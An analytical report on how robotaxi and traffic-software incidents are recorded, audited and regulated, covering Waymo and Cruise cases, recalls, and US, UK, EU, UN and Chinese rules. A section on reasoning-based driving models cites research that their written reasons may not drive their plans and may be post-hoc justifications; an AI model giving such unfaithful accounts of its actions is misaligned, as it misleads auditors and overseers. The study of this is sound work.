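A safety case predicts how a system will behave, and an incident can show that part of the prediction was wrong. To find that part, an investigator has to work out what the system detected, which actions it evaluated and why it selected one of them. Video from the street rarely settles this, so the investigator usually needs records from inside the car. At the junction on 8 May 2026, a bystander would have seen a Waymo car stop for a police officer and then drive off, which several software errors could explain. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that Waymo's analysis found its software did not fully maintain the officer's order while other vehicles hid him.

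### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs the sensor data the car received, starting early enough to include any earlier data the decision depended on. The auditor also needs the exact versions of the software and map, along with any settings the operator had changed remotely that day.

The system's estimate of the scene shows whether it detected a row of cones and whether it inferred that they closed the lane. The options it rejected are just as useful if the log includes their scores. Suppose a car assigned a penalty of 20 to continuing and 21 to stopping, so it continued. A tiny error could have changed that decision, whereas a penalty of 90 for stopping would suggest that the priorities were wrong.

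The record should also include messages to and from the cloud and the remote assistants, along with the images each assistant saw. Otherwise, an auditor could blame the driving software for a mistake that began with a person, such as the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin.

All these computers need synchronised clocks. Suppose the operator's server logs an assistant's reply at 8:00:00 and the car logs its departure at 8:00:01. If the car's clock is two seconds fast, the car actually left one second before the reply.

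Regulations require recorders to store much less than this. The US rule for crash recorders, known as event data recorders, specifies what a recorder must store but does not require manufacturers to fit one. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires a separate recorder for automated driving.

| Required record | US crash recorder | UN Regulation No. 157 recorder |
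|---|---|---|
| Sensor images | No | No |
| Software version | No | Yes |
| Map version | No | No |
| Estimate of the scene, rejected options | No | No |
| Messages to and from remote staff | No | No |
| Time | Relative to the crash | Date and time, to about a second |
| Period covered | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 under a 2024 amendment | 2,500 events, or about six months of use |

The US recorder stores measurements such as speed, throttle and braking. The UN recorder logs events such as the system switching on, prompting the driver to take over or starting an emergency manoeuvre. This log can help show whether a person or the system was driving, but it does not show why the system made a particular manoeuvre.

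A crash recorder also needs a trigger. Under the US rule, the trigger is an airbag deployment or a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. A 2,200 kg car that hits a 30 kg child at 6 mph loses only about 0.1 km/h from the impact, which is too little to trigger the recorder. Driving into a closed lane without hitting anything would not trigger it either.

Robotaxi operators record far more for their own use, but they cannot keep everything. If each car's sensors produced one gigabyte a second, 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day would generate 108 million gigabytes daily. An operator could keep full sensor data only around unusual events, such as hard braking or a request for help, and store a smaller log of estimates and decisions for the whole day. At 100 kilobytes a second, this log would be 3.6 gigabytes per car per day, which is cheap enough to keep for months.

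### Auditing harm spread over many people

A poor route recommendation may leave no incident to investigate. If an app adds one minute to each of 3,000 trips, it wastes 50 hours, but no driver will notice. An auditor therefore needs records of the whole service: the travel times it used and how old they were, the closures it had received, the goal it was optimising, and how many drivers it sent along each route, counted every few minutes.

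Even a complete log from one company may not reveal the cause. Suppose three companies' apps each send 300 cars an hour down a street that can carry 600. Each log shows a level of traffic the street could handle, and only someone who combines the logs can see the overload.

For traffic lights, the record should include detector readings and faults, every change of the lights, the predicted delay under the alternatives, and any limit that overrode the optimiser. It should also show waiting times separately for each approach and for pedestrians, because an average could hide a driver's five-minute wait on a side street.

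None of these records shows how traffic would have moved without the optimiser. An operator can estimate this by randomly choosing which days to run it. Suppose average trip time varies from day to day with a standard deviation of two minutes. Detecting a one-minute effect with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, then takes about 63 days with the optimiser on and 63 with it off. This method works for everyday congestion. For a wildfire or a single closure, the auditor has to simulate the traffic and guess which routes drivers would have chosen without the optimiser.

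### Replaying the log

In log replay, engineers feed the recorded sensor data into the software that was driving at the time. If it makes the same decision, they can examine each step and change one input at a time. For the 8 May collision, they could remove the vehicles that hid the officer. If the car then kept waiting, the blocked view had led it to move.

The same software may not make the same decision twice, even when given the same data. Neural networks run on chips that add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change the last digits of a result, which can change a close decision. If a car stops when its software estimates more than a 50% chance that a lane is closed, 50.0001% and 49.9999% lead to opposite actions. Auditors should therefore replay the incident many times. If the car enters the closed lane in 30 runs out of 100, a single replay would probably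 have led them to clear the software wrongly.

Replaying the log is also a poor way to test a repair. Suppose new software brakes at 4 metres per second squared where the old software held its speed. After two seconds the car would be 8 metres behind its recorded position. The log contains no images from that position at that moment, and it does not show how other drivers would have responded to the braking. Engineers have to simulate both, so the result depends on the simulator as well as the log.

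The method also depends on someone keeping the evidence, and staff on the Cambrian line failed to do so. A robotaxi operator that updates its whole fleet within days needs to archive the old software, and probably some of the old computers, for as long as an investigation might last.

### What another driver would have done

Counterfactual simulation recreates an incident with a different driver. Waymo used it to defend its car after the collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026.

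NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 am, a nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign near an elementary school. She moved quickly between her vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it, into the path of an empty Waymo car travelling at 17 mph. The road was dry and the weather clear. The car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. The NTSB has not published an impact speed or compared the car with a human driver.

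Both figures come from the company. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. It attributes the 14 mph figure to a peer-reviewed model but does not name the model or give the reaction time and braking it assumed. Peer review of a model does not cover the inputs that a company later chooses for a particular crash.

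In a rough calculation where both drivers start at 17 mph and brake at 8 metres per second squared, slowing to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres and slowing to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres. For the claim to hold, the human would have to start braking 2 metres later, which is about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. That is a believable difference between a computer and an attentive person.

The starting speed matters even more. The table assumes that the Waymo car began braking half a second after the girl appeared, which puts it about 7 metres from her when she appeared. The first two rows match Waymo's figures by design.

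| Driver | Speed (mph) | Delay before braking (seconds) | Impact speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | 17 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Attentive human | 17 | 0.76 | 14 |
| Attentive human | 25 | 0.76 | 25 |
| Attentive human | 15 | 0.76 | 9 |
| Attentive human | 12 | 0.76 | Stops 1.1 metres short |
| Waymo car | 15 | 0.50 | Stops 0.8 metres short |

The calculation assumes the girl stayed in the same place, but she was moving and might have been clear of a slower car or further into its path. Even so, a human with slower reactions could have avoided her by approaching at 12 mph. The speed limit where she was hit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

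NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time and whether it obeyed the speed limits. The *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver who noticed those surroundings might have slowed down before the girl appeared.

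Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, points out that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that the collision with the child would have been much worse at a higher speed (KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*).

Starting both drivers at the same speed is a fair way to compare their reactions, and Waymo's claim is plausible as a claim about reactions. But the comparison leaves out the decision to approach at 17 mph, which is also part of driving. A more informative analysis would include results for several speeds and reaction times, so readers could judge which driver is the right comparison.

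The simulation must also reproduce the scene accurately. According to NHTSA's notice, the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's later account, drawing on video from the school and the car, describes a queue at a stop sign. A simulated driver who expects people to get out of parked cars may behave differently from one passing a line of traffic.

### Do a model's stated reasons explain its actions?

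Some newer driving models write a reason in words, such as "slow down because the lane ahead is closed", before they produce a path. An auditor could read these reasons far more easily than millions of parameters, but the reasons are useful as evidence only if they influenced the path.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Xurui Song and colleagues tested whether vision-language models rely on written reasoning when they plan how to drive. They trained models on driving scenes paired with written reasoning, then removed different kinds of information and measured how well the models planned. Removing the reasoning made little difference, but planning became much worse without information about the car's own motion and its route. The models also gave more attention to that information than to the reasoning when they planned. The researchers suggest that the reasoning was a by-product of training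 and did not determine the plan. This finding may not hold for models with other designs.

A model's explanation can also be poorly connected to what the cameras show. DriveBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested 12 vision-language models with clear images, degraded images and no images. The models often gave plausible answers even without images, apparently by relying on general knowledge and cues in the question. An auditor who read such an answer could wrongly conclude that the car had detected the hazard described in it.

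NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* paper (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved the consistency between a model's reasoning and its actions by 37%. Greater consistency makes contradictions between the two more informative, but a model could learn to choose its path first and then write a reason that fits.

An auditor can directly test whether a model's stated reason affected its driving by changing the reason and seeing whether the path changes. For example, the auditor could replace "the lane is closed" with "the lane is open" in 100 recorded scenes and let the model continue from there. If it produced the same path in 95 of them, the stated reason probably had little effect. The auditor needs access to the model itself, because saved explanations can't be tested this way.

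### How Cruise's incomplete account came out

Good records are little use to a regulator that sees only part of them. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, later found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and therefore tried to pull over. The video shows the dragging, but explaining it required the car's internal records.

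Cruise staff met officials the next day. California's DMV said the staff showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened and did not point out the dragging to the agency. Poor internet connections had also interfered with playback. The firm blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them.

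The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and asked Cruise for the full video. It received the video on 13 October and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA had also left out the dragging.

The fines came to about $2.1 million: $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 in a criminal case in which Cruise admitted filing a false report. Losing the permits hurt the company much more. Cruise halted driverless service across the country, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

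Two agencies discovered the omission because they happened to compare what they knew, which is an unreliable way to find one. If the DMV had received the original file on the first day, it would not have depended on a video call or on what Cruise's staff chose to mention.

### What was public before a recall

Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened. Most of the public learned of it five days later from the company's post, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). Incidents without a collision can take longer to become public.

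The closed-lane recall of November 2026, number 26E086, lists 11 incidents. Earlier news coverage described only four cars, three in the Burlingame construction zone on 5 November and one at the police traffic break the next day (The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Seven incidents became public only through the recall if the filing counts all four cars, or eight if it does not treat the police traffic break as a closed lane.

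On 6 November, Waymo had already restricted where its cars could drive to keep them away from closed freeway lanes, according to Tiền Phong. Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, so Waymo added further restrictions over the next two days. People following the news would not have known that the first restrictions had failed. California's DMV also did not announce its 11 November freeway ban until 17 November (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

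### Confidentiality and privacy

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Videos of incidents show passengers and bystanders, including an injured child in Santa Monica. Trip records can reveal where someone lives or sees a doctor, and removing names offers little protection. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in the mobile-phone records of 1.5 million users. Detailed logs may also help competitors, and engineers may write less candidly if they expect strangers to read their notes.

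These arguments against publishing the raw data are much weaker against giving it to an investigator who must keep it confidential. In US aviation, the NTSB can already listen to a cockpit voice recording, but the law forbids it to publish the audio and lets it release only the relevant parts of a transcript.

For a robotaxi incident, the public could receive the time, the street, the software version, what the car did and whether anyone was in danger. Those details would have revealed all 11 closed-lane incidents without exposing a passenger's trip or Waymo's source code. For navigation apps, counts of cars on each street would usually be enough, provided the company withheld counts small enough to identify someone.

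A regulator also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. Soon after an incident, the operator could send the regulator a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the log. Any edit to the log would change the code. The hash does not reveal the log's contents, but the regulator can use it months later to confirm that the log has not changed since the hash was computed. If the operator had left out one camera's recording from the start, the hash would still match, so the regulator would also need a list of the files each car normally records.

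## What can regulators see, require and stop?

An authentic log is of little use to a regulator that cannot demand it or act on it. Several authorities share these powers over robotaxis. In San Francisco, a federal agency can order a company to repair a defect, one state agency can take its cars off the road, and another licenses it to charge fares. The city has very little power over the cars, even though they block its streets when they fail.

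### Approval before service

The United States has no federal approval procedure for new vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but none tests how well an ADS drives. A robotaxi with ordinary seats and controls can therefore meet them all without any federal official examining its software.

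Some states also require permits. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains how two agencies share this work in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles must be satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk, and it must approve any expansion of the operating area in advance. The commission then reviews the company's plan for keeping passengers safe.

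The DMV approved Waymo's latest expansion on 21 November 2025, a month before the San Francisco blackout. In May 2026, the commission's staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams, operational measures and messages to passengers. Staff could consider only whether the plan met the commission's existing requirements, and they approved it in August.

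Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the national government authorises vehicles as self-driving and makes a named company responsible for how each one drives. A service with no driver on board also needs a licensed operator. The Act's safety principles are meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

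Under the European Union's type approval system, a national authority examines each vehicle type before sale, and its approval is valid in every member state. The EU extended this system to fully automated vehicles in 2022, initially for no more than 1,500 cars of each type a year. National governments still decide where these vehicles may operate.

A United Nations forum adopted common rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, evidence that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and a recorder for safety data, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also monitor performance after the cars enter service.

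Governments adopted identical rules for self-driving cars under two treaties that impose different obligations, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026) describes. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. A government that votes for a rule under the 1998 agreement must consider adopting it at home but need not do so. The American vote for the rules therefore did not replace self-certification.

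The rules under the 1958 agreement were not yet in force in early December 2026. An official of the UN working party expected them to take effect in January 2027. WAM reported in June that they would take effect in about a month, but January is more consistent with the treaty, which gives governments six months to object.

| Jurisdiction | Approval before service | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
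| United States | No federal approval, permits in some states | In force |
| United Kingdom | National authorisation and a licensed operator | Act passed in 2024, full system planned for 2027 |
| European Union | Type approval, valid in all member states | In force since 2022 |
| UN, 1958 agreement | Type approval under common rules | Adopted, expected in force in January 2027 |
| China | Local permits, with a national standard to come | Standard due in force on 1 July 2027 |

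### What companies must report

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Under amendments made in June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash if, for example, someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It must report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000. Waymo reported the Santa Monica collision five days after the car hit the girl, according to NHTSA (2026).

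The order covers only crashes, so a company need not report a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, or one that blocks an ambulance. Media reports led NHTSA to open its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). If nobody had filmed the incident, NHTSA might not have learned that a Waymo car came out of a side street and drove around the front of a bus, close to students who were getting off.

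NHTSA has much more access once it opens an investigation, because it can send a company detailed questions and fine it for not answering. A senator who writes to a company cannot impose such a fine, and the seven companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned about remote assistance did not disclose how often their vehicles need it. In March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the use of remote assistance.

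Since the DMV approved new rules in April 2026, California police have been able to cite an autonomous vehicle company when its car breaks a traffic law (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). The citations give regulators another source of information on dangerous driving that does not end in a crash, but they will miss many violations because an officer has to see each one.

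Besides the hotline with its 30-second limit, the same rules require every car to have a two-way voice link so that emergency services can speak directly to a remote human operator. Regulators may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars fail to comply with an official order to leave or avoid an area.

British law will go further in one respect, because the 2024 Act makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or withhold safety information from them. That could discourage incomplete accounts like the one Cruise gave in 2023.

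### A recall that may not have removed the hazard

Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 stemmed from software meant to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, according to NHTSA, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as an obstruction and drove on. This is consistent with Koopman's suggestion that the fault was new that autumn and that Waymo's checks had missed it.

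Waymo found the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. It updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December, it filed recall 25E084 for 3,067 vehicles. By then the remedy had been in place for more than three weeks, so the filing changed nothing in the cars. Waymo believed the updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

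Austin's school district had already complained in its letter to Waymo that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Government Technology. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school times, as the district wanted, but did not order it to stop (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). NHTSA has no quick way to halt a service during school hours, because to force a recall on an unwilling company it has to investigate, hear the company's objections and perhaps defend its decision in court.

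NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026 to determine whether Waymo's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, and NHTSA wants to know what caused them. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

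A repair can satisfy the law and leave the hazard in place because the law requires the manufacturer to fix a particular defect. The manufacturer describes the defect, chooses the repair and reports how many vehicles have received it. NHTSA does not have to test the repair before vehicles receive it. In this recall, the defect was that the software wrongly determined that the car was obstructing a bus. The hazard is a car passing children who are crossing the road, which can have other causes. One was the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin in January 2026, and even a perfect repair of the recalled defect might not have prevented that violation.

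Suppose a fleet illegally passes school buses 100 times a year, 60 times because of a software defect, 25 because the cars do not detect the buses' signals, and 15 because assistants give the cars wrong answers. An update that completely fixes the defect still leaves 40 violations a year. If the fleet then doubles in size, there would be 80, even with the update in every car. A later software release could also bring the defect back.

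Neither NHTSA's finding nor Waymo's reply shows whether the cars have improved. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo completed the update. If the later incidents were spread over 35 school weeks, they could make up more than half of the total even if the weekly rate had dropped by almost three-quarters. The public cannot check this, because the total number of incidents is hidden in the published notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

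Citations are a weak measure of the cars' behaviour. The first known case of the defect did not lead to a citation, and schools were closed for part of the period since March. A better measure would be how many stopped school buses the cars met each month and how many they passed illegally. Waymo could probably count both from its cars' camera footage.

If NHTSA finds the remedy inadequate, it can require another. The NTSB, which is investigating the Austin incidents, can only make recommendations. The freeway recall of June 2026 was similar because cars entered closed lanes again after the update.

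### California's freeway ban

States can act faster through permits than federal regulators can through a recall. On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. The incidents had continued into November despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's own corrections, according to CBS News.

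The California DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits in 2023. In 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways but let it continue on surface streets, as Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports. The April 2026 rules had given the agency power to impose such targeted restrictions, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). A regulator may act sooner if it can restrict part of a service instead of having to shut down all of it.

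The order has no end date. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV's announced conditions do not include a pass mark. To show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes, Waymo would need to encounter about 3,000 closures without wrongly entering one. The company told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, which could supply some of this evidence.

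California's authority ends at the state line (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo voluntarily stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, and could resume them without California's agreement. The cars run similar software everywhere, so a hazard serious enough for an emergency order in one state probably exists in the others too.

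The freeway ban makes some trips longer and more expensive for passengers (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). It also puts more cars on city streets.

### China's permit freeze

Three Chinese national agencies responded to the Wuhan stoppage in April 2026 by meeting officials from cities with robotaxis and calling for safety reviews, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The article's unnamed sources said the authorities had also stopped issuing new permits. Companies across the industry could not enlarge their fleets, start new tests or enter another city, though services outside Wuhan continued.

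The freeze may have been less strict than this suggests. Pony.ai, a rival of Baidu, had 1,446 vehicles at the end of March and 1,975 at the end of June, according to Báo Mới's *Các hãng taxi tự lái Trung Quốc tăng số lượng phương tiện* (2026). The company may have received permits for the extra vehicles before April, or some cities may have kept issuing permits.

The freeze has ended in practice. The Straits Times, again citing unnamed sources, reported that some cities resumed issuing permits after the industry review finished in late June (*China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026)). Apollo Go was back in three districts of Wuhan by 3 August, according to 凤凰网. In October, the carmaker Xpeng announced that it had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou (China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026)).

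A national freeze limits how many cars a shared fault can stop, and it pressures every company to look for similar weaknesses. But neither Baidu nor the government had explained the Wuhan failure by the time permits resumed, so other companies could not check their own systems for the same fault, and residents could not tell whether Baidu had fixed it.

### When a car loses its remote helpers

China's new mandatory standard could address one suspected cause of the Wuhan stoppage. 凤凰网 reports that if communications become unstable or remote assistance fails, the version officials submitted for approval in June 2026 requires the car to carry out a reasonable strategy with its own onboard systems and forbids leaving the problem to remote helpers.

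The authorities approved the standard on 30 July as GB 44721—2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to IT之家's *我国首部 L3/L4 智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统安全要求强制性国标正式发布，2027 年 7 月起实施* (2026). The ministry's summary of the final text mentions rules for reaching a minimal risk condition but not the clause on lost communications. That clause is probably still in the standard, since the June version was the last before approval.

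China's mandatory national safety standard for autonomous driving systems applies to Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles and requires them to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver. Inspectors will examine the manufacturer's safety organisation and its safety case, and an independent laboratory will test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on roads. Baidu's Apollo business and 18 vehicle manufacturers were among the main drafters, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026).

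The new rule's effect depends largely on what counts as a "reasonable" strategy. According to the press account of the Wuhan stoppage, cars that lost contact acted on their own by stopping where they were. If an inspector accepts that as reasonable, the rule would not have kept the ring road clear. A stricter test would be to cut the connection to 100 cars at once and count how many leave the traffic lanes.

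### Who regulates the network?

Vehicle regulators examine one car or one type of car, but the December blackout in San Francisco became serious because hundreds of cars needed help at the same time. NHTSA could treat a car's rule for when to request help as a software defect, but it has no standard for how many remote assistants a fleet needs. California's DMV could require a minimum number of assistants as a condition of a permit. The city cannot set that condition, although it knows where its ambulances were delayed.

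The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System protested Waymo's application to expand, warning that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks and citing the San Francisco blackout. The commission's staff rejected the protest because the DMV handles safe driving and local control belongs in a separate rulemaking. The rejection was probably correct under the commission's procedures, but it meant that the commission could not consider a plausible failure when deciding whether to let Waymo carry paying passengers in the transit agency's area.

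Software that optimises traffic has even less oversight. No safety regulator approves a navigation app's routing before release. Traffic lights have technical standards, but the road authority that bought the system is usually responsible for judging whether the timings leave pedestrians waiting too long or send traffic towards a closed road.

The EU AI Act fills part of this gap. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the maker intends it as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. The maker must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, document the design and build in automatic logging. The system must also be accurate and robust, and people must be able to oversee it. A city that uses such a system must assign trained staff to supervise it and monitor its performance. In most cases, the maker assesses its own compliance.

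The EU amended the Act in July 2026, delaying the start of these duties by sixteen months to 2 December 2027. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, though those for public authorities have a separate deadline.

The Act may not cover many of the optimisers that cause congestion. It defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A learned replacement for a conflict monitor would clearly qualify. A program that only adjusts green times is harder to classify, because the conflict monitor still prevents collisions if the program fails. A navigation app that sends too many drivers down one street would probably fall outside the definition.

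### National rules or local powers?

Companies want one set of rules because their cars cross city boundaries many times a day. Waymo told the California commission that letting cities veto its service would create a patchwork of local regulations. If each of California's more than 480 cities had its own rules for how a robotaxi must drive, companies would have to check every software update against all of them, and fixes could take longer to reach the cars. Manufacturers make a similar argument for common international rules, since a vehicle designed for one country may not be legal in another.

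Local permission has drawbacks. In China, some cities open a large area to robotaxis but license very few cars, so a company must either make passengers wait or serve only part of the area. Approval in one Chinese city also does not carry over to the next. Delays in approval can harm disabled people, and groups representing blind Californians were among the 29 supporters of Waymo's expansion.

The cities' case is that they have to deal with the consequences when a fleet fails. San Francisco's dispatchers and firefighters had to handle stalled robotaxis, but the state had decided where those cars could operate. A state official is also unlikely to know which street an ambulance needs on the night of a fireworks show. Failures will matter more as fleets grow. The International Energy Agency, cited by The Korea Herald, forecasts between 700,000 and three million robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities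 by 2035. That is an average of at least 8,750 cars per city, about ten times the number that made long stops in San Francisco.

National rules suit questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as how a car should respond to a school bus. Local knowledge matters more when deciding how many cars can be near a stadium, which streets they must avoid during an event and where they can park in a blackout. Britain's Act roughly follows this division. The national government assesses the vehicle, but a permit for a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, and the government must first consult traffic authorities and emergency services. A city could still refuse consent to protect existing taxi firms, so the law would work better if refusals had to be based on evidence about safety or traffic.
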